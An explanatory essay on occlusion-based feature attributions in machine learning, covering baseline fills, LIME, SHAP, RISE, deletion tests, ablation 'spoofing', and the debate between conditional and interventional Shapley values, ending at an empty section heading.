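# Do Occlusion-Based Attributions Measure What a Model Relies On or How It Reacts to Unnatural Inputs?

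## What does an occlusion attribution compute?

Occlusion is a technique for explaining why a machine-learning model gave a particular answer. An analyst covers, silences or deletes part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "dog" with probability 0.9, and the probability falls to 0.3 when a grey patch covers the animal's face. The face then gets a score of 0.6.

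Scores of this kind are feature attributions, which give each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a tenth of a second of sound) a number for how much it contributed to one output of one model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, states the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" The answer is hard to read from a neural network directly, because its output comes from a very large number of numerical weights that mean little individually. Occlusion needs no access to those weights, so anyone who can submit inputs and read outputs can run it, which makes it attractive to outside auditors.

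### The basic calculation

The method goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes located the object in a picture or used the surroundings. They slid a grey square across test images and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position of the square. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

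Zeiler and Fergus mapped the probability itself. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, wrote the idea down as a subtraction, with zero as the replacement value. In general form it reads:

score of part i = f(x) − f(x with part i replaced by r)

Here f is the model's output for the class of interest, x is the original input, and r is the fill (often called the baseline) that the analyst puts in place of the removed part. A positive score means the output was higher with the original part than with the fill, and a negative score means it was lower.

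To use the formula, an analyst divides the input into parts, chooses a fill, runs the model on each altered copy and subtracts. The size of the parts can affect the result. When Ancona and colleagues occluded the same image with grey patches of several sizes, the attribution centred on the main subject only with the larger patches. Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, slides a rectangular window over the input and averages the differences wherever windows overlap. It fills the window with zeros unless the user chooses another fill. Zero is black if pixel values start at zero, but it is the average colour of the dataset if the developer has shifted the values so that their mean is zero.

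Occlusion needs a fill because a typical network has a fixed set of inputs and no setting for "absent". Ancona and colleagues point out that the analyst must simulate absence with a value the input could also take in real data, so a placeholder and a real observation can be identical.

The choice of r can change the sign of a feature's score even when the model stays the same. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the features, and one feature has weight w and value x. Replacing x with r changes that feature's share of the sum from wx to wr. The other terms cancel, so the score is w(x − r). If w = 2 and x = 0.2, a fill of 0 gives 2 × (0.2 − 0) = +0.4, so the feature appears to have raised the output. A fill of 0.5 gives 2 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.6, so the feature appears to have lowered it.

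The choice of fill can also change how features rank. Ancona and colleagues use a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. For someone who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, a fill of zero gives scores of $105,000 and $10,000, so the first investment looks far more important. If the fill values instead come from an investor who put $95,000 into the first and nothing into the second, the scores become $5,250 and $10,000, and the second investment ranks higher.

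Each of these numbers is correct for a comparison with a particular alternative, and "contribution" has no meaning until that alternative is specified. Unusual inputs don't cause this ambiguity, because a linear model applies the same weight to every value. They do cause a second problem in complex models, whose behaviour on an unusual input may have little to do with their behaviour on an ordinary one.

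*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example in which zero, the usual default, is a poor replacement value. A model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the analyst uses zero to represent a missing reading, the model receives the reading of a dying patient. If a patient's blood sugar really were zero, it would get no credit for the model's prediction of danger, because replacing zero with zero changes nothing.

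### Averaging over many masks

Removing one part at a time can miss parts that the model uses. If a picture contains two dogs and either would be enough for the label "dog", covering just one leaves the output unchanged, so both score zero. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that, for occlusion and several related methods, feature scores can add up to the true change in output for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly. Three popular methods therefore cover many different sets of parts and combine the results.

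Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The method splits an image into superpixels, which are patches of similar pixels, then switches random sets of them off and records the model's output each time. It fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which superpixels were on, giving more weight to altered images that are closer to the original. Each superpixel's coefficient is its score. Switching a superpixel off means greying it out, so the fill is part of the method's definition. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) ran an implementation that used 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images by default.

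For text, LIME keeps or removes individual words. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that used the individual words of a message, so removing one left an ordinary, slightly shorter collection of words. Images have no similarly natural way to represent a missing part.

SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Starting from an input made entirely of fill, the analyst restores the features one by one, notes how much the output changes when feature j arrives, and averages that change over every possible order of arrival. For n features the score is

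sum over sets S without j of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(x with S and j kept) − f(x with only S kept) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S and every feature that is not kept takes its fill. In the picture with two dogs, whichever dog arrives first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a score of one half where simple occlusion gave zero. The scores always sum to f(x) minus the output for the all-fill input.

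*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which proposed SHAP, defines the output for a partial input as the model's expected output given the features that are present. This expectation is hard to estimate, so software approximates it. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) distinguishes Baseline SHAP, which gives each missing feature one fixed value, from Background SHAP, which draws the missing values from a dataset and averages the predictions. Choosing the dataset is again choosing a fill. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), different background data define different target values, so two analysts using different background data would not converge on the same scores however many samples they drew.

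RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) multiplies the image by thousands of soft-edged random masks that dim some regions towards zero. A pixel's score is the model's average output over the masks that leave it visible. The model still receives the dimmed regions as dark areas, even though RISE doesn't subtract one output from another.

Averaging thus accounts for interactions between features, but the result still depends on the fill. For the linear model above, a Shapley calculation with a fixed fill returns w(x − r), as simple occlusion does. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) fitted 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, into one framework that defines each method by three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it analyses, and how it summarises each feature's influence.

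### The deletion and insertion tests

Since nobody has a list of correct scores for a real network, researchers grade attributions indirectly. In the deletion test, the analyst removes the highest-scored pixels first, a few more at each step, and tracks the probability of the original class. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, write the result as an average over L steps:

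deletion score = (1/L) × sum over k = 1 to L of f(x with its k highest-scored pixels replaced)

A steep fall gives a low score, which counts as good for the attribution. The insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred canvas and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a fast rise counts as good.

Both tests need a fill, so the analyst uses a fill both to make the attribution and to grade it. Suppose a model responds badly to black patches in certain places. An attribution made with black patches will give those places high scores, and a deletion test that also uses black will confirm the scores, whether or not the model uses those places in ordinary pictures. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, regard such grading as circular because it rewards a match between the two fills, and they declined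 to use it.

Petsiuk and colleagues, who designed the insertion and deletion tests, recognised that a fill could mislead a classifier. They observed that an oval region revealed on a plain canvas might lead it to answer "balloon". They therefore started insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges and gave higher scores for every method. For deletion they kept a constant colour, because they reasoned that a good classifier can reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring would not lower the output quickly enough. These are sensible engineering reasons, but they mean that the fills were chosen partly by the size of the effect, and a large effect may come from the fill itself.

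The tests also differ in how far their inputs are from real data. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first inputs stay close to the real image, while insertion starts far from it, with a black canvas. For a similar reason, Gevaert and colleagues delete at most 15% of the pixels.

### Fills in common use

Researchers soon began using fills other than the grey square. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2016 overview of the early methods, records that Zhou and colleagues had replaced it with a patch of random pixels by 2014. For sound, García-Peguinho and colleagues apply fills to the spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. For language, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, replace each removed word with a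 special string. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, instead recommend using all zeros in place of the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model.

| Input | Fill | What takes the place of the removed part |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Constant colour | Black, grey or the dataset's average colour |
| Image | Noise | Random pixel values |
| Image | Blur | An average of the neighbouring pixels |
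| Audio | Zero | Silence |
| Audio | Mean | Each frequency's average strength over the clip |
| Audio | Gaussian noise | Random strengths, scaled to that average |
| Text | Deletion | Nothing; the remaining words close up |
| Text | Placeholder | A mask token, or a string such as UNKWORDS |
| Text | Zero embedding | A vector of zeros in place of the word's vector |

Numerical tables raise the same problem. Sridhar and colleagues fill gaps in them with the column's mean. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) report in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* that analysts still often use the zero vector, although the choice of baseline can change the attributions significantly.

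Every fill in the table has some defect. A constant colour cannot remove a region that already has that colour. Blur avoids hard edges but leaves part of the information in place. Noise destroys more of the information but adds fine-grained texture that ordinary photographs lack. Sturmfels and colleagues also tried the image farthest from the original in pixel values, which avoids the problem with a constant colour. However, this image fails to represent absence because it contains a good deal of information about the original.

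### Rival standards for a neutral fill

Because of these defects, researchers have looked for a test to identify a neutral fill, one that carries no information about the answer. Most proposed tests are based on the model's output when the fill replaces the entire input.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a fill whose score is close to zero. Ancona and colleagues defend the all-zero input on similar grounds. Given that input, a network with no additive constants and with activation functions that pass through the origin outputs exactly zero for every class, and in practice the output is often close to zero. They still call the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary".

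Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*, ask instead for equal probabilities across all classes, to represent "I don't know". For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, that means 0.001 each. When they fed an all-black image to one such classifier, VGG19, it gave 0.076 to "matchstick" and 0.057 to "nematode". They then adjusted the image by about five units or less on a scale of 0 to 255, until no class had a probability above 0.0036. The adjusted image still looked black, and in the example they show, the attribution hardly changed. Because such a small adjustment can remove the high score for "matchstick", the equal-probability standard seems to test a peculiarity of the network as much as the content of the picture. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) has a related aim and chooses the fill that gives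 the model's outputs the highest entropy, which peaks when all classes have equal probability.

Some models score each label separately, since a recording can contain both speech and rain. For these models, García-Peguinho and colleagues define an information-free input as one that gives each label a probability of 0.5, and add that no fill can guarantee such an input. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) also use 0.5 in their two-class experiments, but because they place the neutral point where the user's decision changes. That point need not be 0.5.

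The remaining standard is how often a model predicts each class on clean data. Sridhar and colleagues compare these frequencies with those on inputs with randomly removed features, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. Unlike the other standards, this one covers partly filled inputs, the kind that occlusion uses.

These standards conflict because they rest on different ideas of having no information. Suppose a model reads scans in a hospital where one scan in ten shows a tumour and doctors order a biopsy whenever the predicted probability exceeds 0.2. Equal scores require a neutral fill to give "tumour" a probability of 0.5. Someone who knew only the base rate would say 0.1, and Lerma and Lucas allow such an unequal target where there is good reason for it. Under Izzo and colleagues' definition, the neutral value is 0.2, the biopsy threshold.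 If the model gives a patient's scan a probability of 0.3, the Shapley scores must sum to −0.2, +0.2 or +0.1, depending on the standard. The features together can therefore lower or raise the predicted risk under different defensible definitions of neutrality, the same sign flip as in the linear example.

The type of output also matters. Probabilities that must sum to one across 1,000 classes cannot all be 0.5. In the audio models that García-Peguinho and colleagues tested, a probability of 0.5 for each of 527 labels would mean that more than 260 kinds of sound are expected in a single clip.

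A shift away from the clean class frequencies can be a proper response to lost information. Suppose 60% of scans are healthy and a perfectly rational classifier has lost all its evidence. Its best guess is "healthy" every time, so its predictions are 100% healthy, compared with 60% on clean scans, and the divergence is about 0.51. The frequencies can also match even when the classifier makes errors, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the totals.

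Even a fill that meets one of the whole-input standards may work badly when it covers only part of an input and sits next to real content. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero. The altered picture then passes their first check, but attributions computed against it can still contain artefacts of the manipulation.

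### Reliance and reaction

Suppose two classifiers each output 0.9 for the correct label on the photograph of the pomeranian, and 0.3 when a grey square covers its face. The first identifies the breed by the face and fails on ordinary photographs in which the dog has turned away. The second identifies it by the coat and does well on those photographs, but sharp-edged grey squares push its output towards "television". Occlusion gives the face a score of 0.6 for both classifiers.

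The first classifier shows reliance, the part a feature plays in how a model responds to inputs like its training data. The second shows reaction, a change in output that is caused by the fill or the strangeness of the altered input and would occur even if the removed feature didn't matter. Reaction is a particular risk when the altered input is off-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Zeiler and Fergus's example looks more like reliance, since the label that replaced "pomeranian" named something still visible, but they could not have inferred this from the drop in probability alone.

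The second classifier is imaginary, but real models can have the same fault. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain and colleagues (2022) found image classifiers whose answers seemed to follow the pattern of the masking, and García-Peguinho and colleagues found that none of their three audio fills was neutral. A real occlusion score may mix reliance and reaction in any proportion. The subtraction returns only their combined effect, so an auditor would need more than the score to find out how much of it is reliance.

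## Can a drop on an unnatural input show what a fixed model relies on?

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the best-known reason for doubt. Developers assume that the inputs a model receives in use will resemble its training data, and removing features breaks that assumption. If the model then does badly, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar input, and the drop in performance alone doesn't show which. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) opens its account of deletion tests with the same objection.

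### The confounding argument

Hooker and colleagues supported the objection with an experiment on ResNet-50, an image classifier that labels 76.68% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour, and accuracy fell to 0.5%, close to guessing among 1,000 classes. When they trained new copies from scratch on pictures altered in the same way, those copies averaged 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information a classifier needs, so missing information cannot explain the original model's drop in accuracy.

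A retrained network is a different model from the original and may use different features. These figures therefore don't establish that the original lost 13 points of accuracy to missing information and 63 to the strangeness of the pictures.

Suppose every scan in a hospital's archive has two yes-or-no features. Feature x1 is 1 if the scan shows a dark mass, and x2 is 1 if it carries the cancer ward's stamp. The two features always match in this archive. Half the scans are (1,1), with a tumour, and half are (0,0), without one. One model outputs x1. If an analyst replaces x1 with 0 on every scan, this model always outputs 0, meaning no tumour, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. A model retrained on the altered scans learns to use x2 and scores 100%. Retraining therefore recovers 50 points, even though the original model lost them because the feature it used was removed, not because it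 malfunctioned on a strange input.

A similar complication affects a synthetic test by Hooker and colleagues, who generated data with sixteen features that shared a source of noise. Only four contained any signal about the label. When the other twelve were replaced first, a fixed linear model soon lost accuracy, whereas retrained models lost none until the informative four were being replaced too. Hooker and colleagues count the early fall as an error of testing without retraining. But a least-squares model can use the twelve features to subtract the shared noise from the other four, and replacing them puts that noise back. The fixed model therefore did rely on the twelve features, even though they contain no information about the label on their own.

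The confounding argument therefore rules out treating a drop as a measure of how much information about the label the analyst removed. Whether a drop can show what a particular trained model uses is a separate question, and retraining cannot answer it because it produces a new model.

### One model, one cause?

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make a stronger reply in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. For a single trained model, they write, "there is no ambiguity about what causes a drop in model confidence". The analyst replaced some features, and the replacement changed the output. In their view, asking what the output would have been if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

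They are right that the replacement as a whole caused the drop if nothing else in the input changed, because a trained network computes a fixed function. But a replacement removes one value and inserts another, the fill. An analyst can keep the same model, remove the same value and vary only the fill, so it does make sense to ask how much of a drop in one model comes from the fill.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ask this question about the internal components of language models. The internal version of occlusion is called ablation. Researchers overwrite the value a component has computed and measure the damage to the model's answers. Li and Janson divide this damage into "deletion", the loss of information about the input, and "spoofing", the harm done by the new value. The new value may make the model treat the input as a different one. It may also conflict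 with the rest of the input and push later steps of the computation into states that never arose in training.

Their method searches for the constant that does the least damage on average over a task. No constant contains any information about the particular input, so every constant deletes the same thing. The damage from an ordinary fill such as zero then splits into

damage with zero = damage with the best constant + excess

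and the whole excess must come from spoofing. They tested GPT-2-small, an early language model from OpenAI, on sentences that it should complete with the name of the person who receives an object. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage that zero did, and 33.0% of the damage that the component's average value did. At least 89% of the drop under zero, and 67% under the average, was thus due to the fill. Since the search for the best constant is approximate, the true shares may be higher. The best constant may do some spoofing of its own, so what is left is not pure deletion either.

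A component's "off" position can be far from neutral. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) expresses any fill on a scale where the component's true value for one input is at +1, its value for a paired input is at −1, and their midpoint is at 0. On this scale, a fill v is at 2(m − v)/Δ, where m is the midpoint and Δ is the paired input's value minus the original one. Suppose the two values are 10 and 8. Then m = 9 and Δ = −2, so a fill of zero is at −9. An analyst who uses zero to switch the component off has set it nine times as far from the midpoint as the paired input would, and on that input's side.

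Ablations inside an image model give a similar result. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablating each block with a null change of the same size. In the median block, on clean images, the effect specific to the block's content was a quarter as large as the effect of the null change. The measurement also depended on the fill. At a larger image size, the content effect across all blocks was 0.23 percentage points when the fill used averages computed at that size, but disappeared when it used averages computed at the smaller size.

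These results concern internal components and are usually averaged over many inputs, so the percentages don't apply to a grey square on a photograph. But spoofing also occurs at the input. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) fed several common fills to an ImageNet classifier on their own, and the classifier assigned some of them to a class with high confidence. Such a fill adds evidence for another class while it removes the original feature.

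### Four models that agree on every natural input

Unnatural inputs can still be useful despite the damage fills can do, as the hospital example shows. We can compare the model that outputs x1 with three others, which output x2, x1 AND x2 (1 only if both features are 1), and x1 OR x2 (1 if at least one is). The last two columns of the table show how much each model's output drops when an analyst starts from a scan with both features, (1,1), and sets one feature to zero.

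| Model | Output at (1,1) | At (0,0) | At (0,1) | At (1,0) | Drop without x1 | Drop without x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 AND x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 OR x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four models make no errors on the archive. They differ only on (0,1) and (1,0), which never occur there, so the archive alone cannot show which model the hospital has. The zero fill creates these two inputs and produces a different pair of drops for each model.

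Now suppose the analyst instead replaces x1 with a value drawn from natural scans where x2 is 1. That value is always 1, so the fill restores the original input. Every drop is zero for all four models, including the two that would make errors if the stamp were missing. The stamp is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. A model that outputs x2 will miss every tumour at a hospital that doesn't stamp its scans, and a natural fill doesn't reveal this.

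Filling with zeros can also miss features that a model relies on. The OR model uses both features, but each gets a score of zero because either one is enough to keep the output at 1. The two-dog photograph has the same problem, and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes it in a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to zero doesn't change the output. Removing x1 and x2 together does show that the OR model depends on them, because its output falls from 1 to 0. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies this idea to language models, in which backup components can take over when another fails, by testing a component both in the intact network and after disabling others. With many features, however, there are too many combinations to test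 them all.

The result also depends on the starting scan. A zero fill doesn't change the output of any of the four models on a scan without a tumour, (0,0). The analyst would have to add a mass or a stamp to learn anything from that scan.

A programmer could write the AND model in two ways. The first program requires both the mass (x1) and the stamp (x2). The second outputs x2 if the features match and 0 if they don't. On natural scans, the second program copies the stamp, and its output drops after x1 is removed only because the features no longer match. The first program relies on the mass and the second reacts to a mismatch, but they give the same output on all four possible inputs, so no choice of fill can separate them. Telling them apart would require looking inside the model or, with inputs richer than two bits, checking whether equally strange changes elsewhere produce the same drop.

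Li and Janson's method doesn't resolve this case either. For the AND model, the best constant for x1 is 1, because the output then equals x2, which is correct for every natural scan. The damage is zero, so the method counts the whole drop under a zero fill as spoofing, even though the model requires both features. The method measures whether the rest of the model could do as well without information about x1, not whether the model uses x1. The two coincide for the model that outputs x1, because fixing x1 at either 0 or 1 gives the wrong answer on half of the archive.

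A drop on an unnatural input can show that a fixed model reads a feature, and sometimes only such a drop can. To treat the drop as evidence of reliance, an auditor must also assume that the same computation produces the model's ordinary answers. This assumption is safe for the model that outputs x1, which does the same thing on every input, but whether it holds for a large neural network is an open question in each case.

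### Social misalignment

Although Hase and colleagues think the cause of a drop is clear, they too object to unnatural inputs, because the resulting explanations are "socially misaligned", meaning that they convey a different kind of information from what people expect. The idea comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a study of explanations that highlight words in a text. A reader would naturally take the highlighted words to be the reason for a decision. If the system chose those words after making the decision, the highlights mislead the reader, even if they correctly record what the system did.

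Hase and colleagues suggest that someone who has heard the usual description of an attribution expects it to reflect how the model learned to treat features as evidence. That expectation holds if the scores depend on the training data and the training procedure, but not if they depend on the random seed (which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples) or the model prior (the tendencies a model has before it sees the data). They argue that training limits the influence of both on familiar inputs. The seed and the prior have much more influence on the output when an input is unlike anything in training, because the model had no similar examples to learn from.

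Their illustration uses BERT, a language model from Google. A developer trains it to judge whether single words are positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary. An analyst then explains a judgement by replacing the word with BERT's mask token, a symbol that stands for a hidden word. Each input is one word long, so the altered input is always the same lone mask token, and the score is

score of word = f(word) − f(mask)

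The mask token never appears in the dictionary, so the developer's training data never taught the model what to output for it.

Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different seeds, both give "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive and "decent" a 0.70 probability. One copy gives the lone mask token 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9. The scores for "excellent" and "decent" are then 0.45 and 0.20 in the first copy, but 0.05 and −0.20 in the second, where "decent" seems to count as evidence of a negative meaning. Both copies give the same output for every word in the dictionary. Their scores differ only because of their outputs for the mask token, which no dictionary entry corrected during training.

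The example is persuasive about the size and sign of a score, but less so about comparisons between words. The mask output is the same for every word, so "excellent" scores 0.25 more than "decent" in both copies. In longer texts, the effect of a mask token can depend on the words around it, so the ranking may change too.

BERT is also a slightly awkward choice because Google trained it to predict words hidden behind the mask token, well before the sentiment fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues count an input as off-distribution if it doesn't come from the fine-tuning data. The lone mask token qualifies by that definition, but the model's response to it may still reflect the earlier training, in which the token stood for a missing word. A symbol that never appeared in any of the model's training would make a cleaner example.

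A more serious difficulty is that the seed can legitimately affect an explanation. In the hospital archive, nothing in the data favours x1 over x2, so one seed might produce the model that outputs x1 and another the model that outputs x2. Zero-filling would give (1,0) for the first and (0,1) for the second, and both explanations would be correct.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a general result of this kind: when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable when a developer retrains with a new seed, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. They checked the proof by computer in the proof language Lean. If one seed yields a model that uses x1 more and another yields a model that uses x2 more, a faithful ranking must change with the seed, so it isn't stable. Only declaring a tie avoids this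 conflict, and a tie makes the ranking incomplete.

The problem is common in practice. Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. In one of their illustrations, a lender's model uses annual income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are closely related. Over 20 retrainings, SHAP can rank income as the main factor about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of many retrained models, which gives equivalent features a tie. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but an applicant turned down by one particular model needs to know what that model used.

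An explanation can thus change with the seed for two reasons. The model may have learned to rely on a different cue, which an auditor should want to know, or training may not have determined how the model responds to the fill, as with the lone mask token. Social misalignment is a fair criticism only in the second case, and variation in scores between seeds doesn't show which case applies.

The claim about readers' expectations also needs evidence about readers. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts compared several versions of the Shapley value. The version they rated clearest draws each missing feature independently, which creates more impossible combinations of feature values than the alternatives. This rating doesn't refute Hase and colleagues, because people can misunderstand an explanation they find clear, but it suggests that readers won't notice the problem by themselves.

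Hase and colleagues need to distinguish reliance from other causes of a drop within one trained model, though their reply to Hooker seemed to dismiss that distinction. They object that scores on unnatural inputs reflect the seed and the prior instead of the removal of "features that a model has learned to rely on". To make the scores reflect reliance, they propose including inputs with replaced words in training, but they concede that they cannot guarantee this removes the influence of the seed.

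### Removal from the model or from the data

A similar dispute concerns how Shapley values should treat missing features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using conditional removal, which draws the missing features from the values they take in natural data when the kept features have their current values. The SHAP software approximates this with interventional removal, which draws the missing features without regard to the kept ones and so combines parts of different inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when all the features are independent, and that using a single fixed fill is a limiting case of interventional removal. Ordinary occlusion with a black square or a mask token is therefore a form of interventional removal.

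Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the software's approximation was right and the definition wrong. Their example is the model that outputs x1, with two features that always match and equally common values of 0 and 1. For the input (1,1), the interventional calculation runs as follows:

- With neither feature kept, the average output is 0.5.
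- With only x1 kept, the output is 1.
- With only x2 kept, x1 is 0 or 1 equally often, so the average output is 0.5.
- With both kept, the output is 1.

Feature x1 adds 0.5 whether it arrives first or second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Feature x2 never adds anything, so its value is 0.

Conditional removal changes the expected output only when x2 alone is kept. Since x2 = 1 occurs only with x1 = 1, that output is now 1. The feature added first contributes 0.5, and the other contributes nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.25, so x2 gets half of the credit even though the model does not use it.

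Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional result with an argument from causality. A program's inputs cause its output, however the things they describe are related in the world. To find the effect of one input, an experimenter sets it without affecting the others. Observing x2 = 1 is different, because the observation also reveals something about x1. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, argue for the same result from the principle that a feature that never affects the output should score zero. Conditional removal violates this principle. They give the example of a fairness rule that forbids a model to use some feature. If the model obeys the rule, an attribution that still credits the feature would be misleading.

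This also happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model had no access to body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it is correlated with features the model did use.

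Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, regard such credit as an advantage. They point out that many formulas can produce the same outputs on all natural data, as the four hospital models do. Interventional removal gives these models different explanations because it uses inputs that will never occur. Conditional removal stays within the natural data, so it gives all four the same explanation, 0.25 for each feature. Frye and colleagues describe this as measuring dependence on the information in a feature rather than the feature's place in the formula.

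They show the danger of the interventional approach using a network that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained it further, penalizing changes in its output when the sex field was flipped. The adjusted network agreed with the original on 98.5% of people and was just as accurate, but its interventional score for sex fell to zero. The conditional scores for the two networks were similar. A company could use this trick to pass an audit without changing how it treats men and women.

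In the hospital example, this is like replacing the model that outputs x1 with the one that outputs x2. The interventional score for x1 correctly falls to zero because the new model doesn't use it. But on the archive, decisions depend as much as before on whether the patient has the feature that x1 records, so it would be a mistake to take the zero score as evidence that they don't.

Frye and colleagues also object that splicing tests a model where its behaviour is uncontrolled. Their clearest case is an outlier detector trained on synthetic data. Normally, all twenty features of a data point are noisy readings of the same hidden bit. In an outlier, the first five are readings of the opposite bit, so an explanation should give those five the highest scores. Interventional removal failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when the noise was lowest and for two-thirds when it was highest.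 Conditional removal failed far less often.

This happens because splicing combines pieces of data points with different hidden bits, creating outliers that the detector flags. The detector's response is almost entirely a reaction to unnatural inputs, but the task was chosen to produce that reaction, since the detector is designed solely to respond to odd combinations. The experiment proves that the problem can be severe, but not that it is as severe in a classifier that sorts ordinary photographs.

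Chen and colleagues propose that the choice should depend on the purpose. For a loan applicant who wants to know what to change, they recommend interventional scores, which they call "true to the model". They trained a linear model of loan defaults, set each applicant's highest-scored features to their average values, and recorded the predicted risk. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This test is nearly circular, though, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change from setting the feature to its average. Janzing and colleagues grade both kinds of removal against that same formula, so their experiments have the same weakness.

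For scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues prefer conditional scores, which they call "true to the data". They used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model they trained tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional scores spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did. Interventional scores also improved when the researchers switched to a kind of model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. This approach took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation.

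*FADO* (2026) points out that both kinds of Shapley value explain the predictions of a fitted model, and that neither identifies the process that generated the data. An attribution that is "true to the data" may therefore not be true to the causes. A gene can receive conditional credit only because it is correlated with one that matters. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) divides the score into a part for the model and a part for the dependence between features. Simple subtraction shows something similar for the model that outputs x1. Conditional removal moves 0.25 of the credit from x1 to x2, and the entire transfer comes from the correlation.

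Even if we settled how to remove features, Shapley values would not fully describe a model. Under interventional removal, each feature scores 0.25 in both the AND and OR models, although AND requires both features and OR requires only one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with independent features, where the two kinds of removal agree. If a model multiplies its features together and each feature averages zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. For the inputs 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each feature scores 0.5.

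The two sides answer different questions. Interventional removal measures how the model's output would change if someone altered one input and left the others alone. Conditional removal measures how much a feature helps predict the model's output on natural data, including through its relationship to the other features. An auditor who wants to know whether decisions differ between men and women in the present population needs conditional removal. One who wants to know whether a tumour detector will fail when the stamps disappear needs interventional removal, because that failure will occur on scans the archive doesn't contain. Conditional removal, done exactly, keeps reactions to unnatural inputs out of the scores, but only by never running the model on the inputs that would show whether it relies on the tumour or the stamp.

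## What do image classifiers respond to when parts of a picture are covered?

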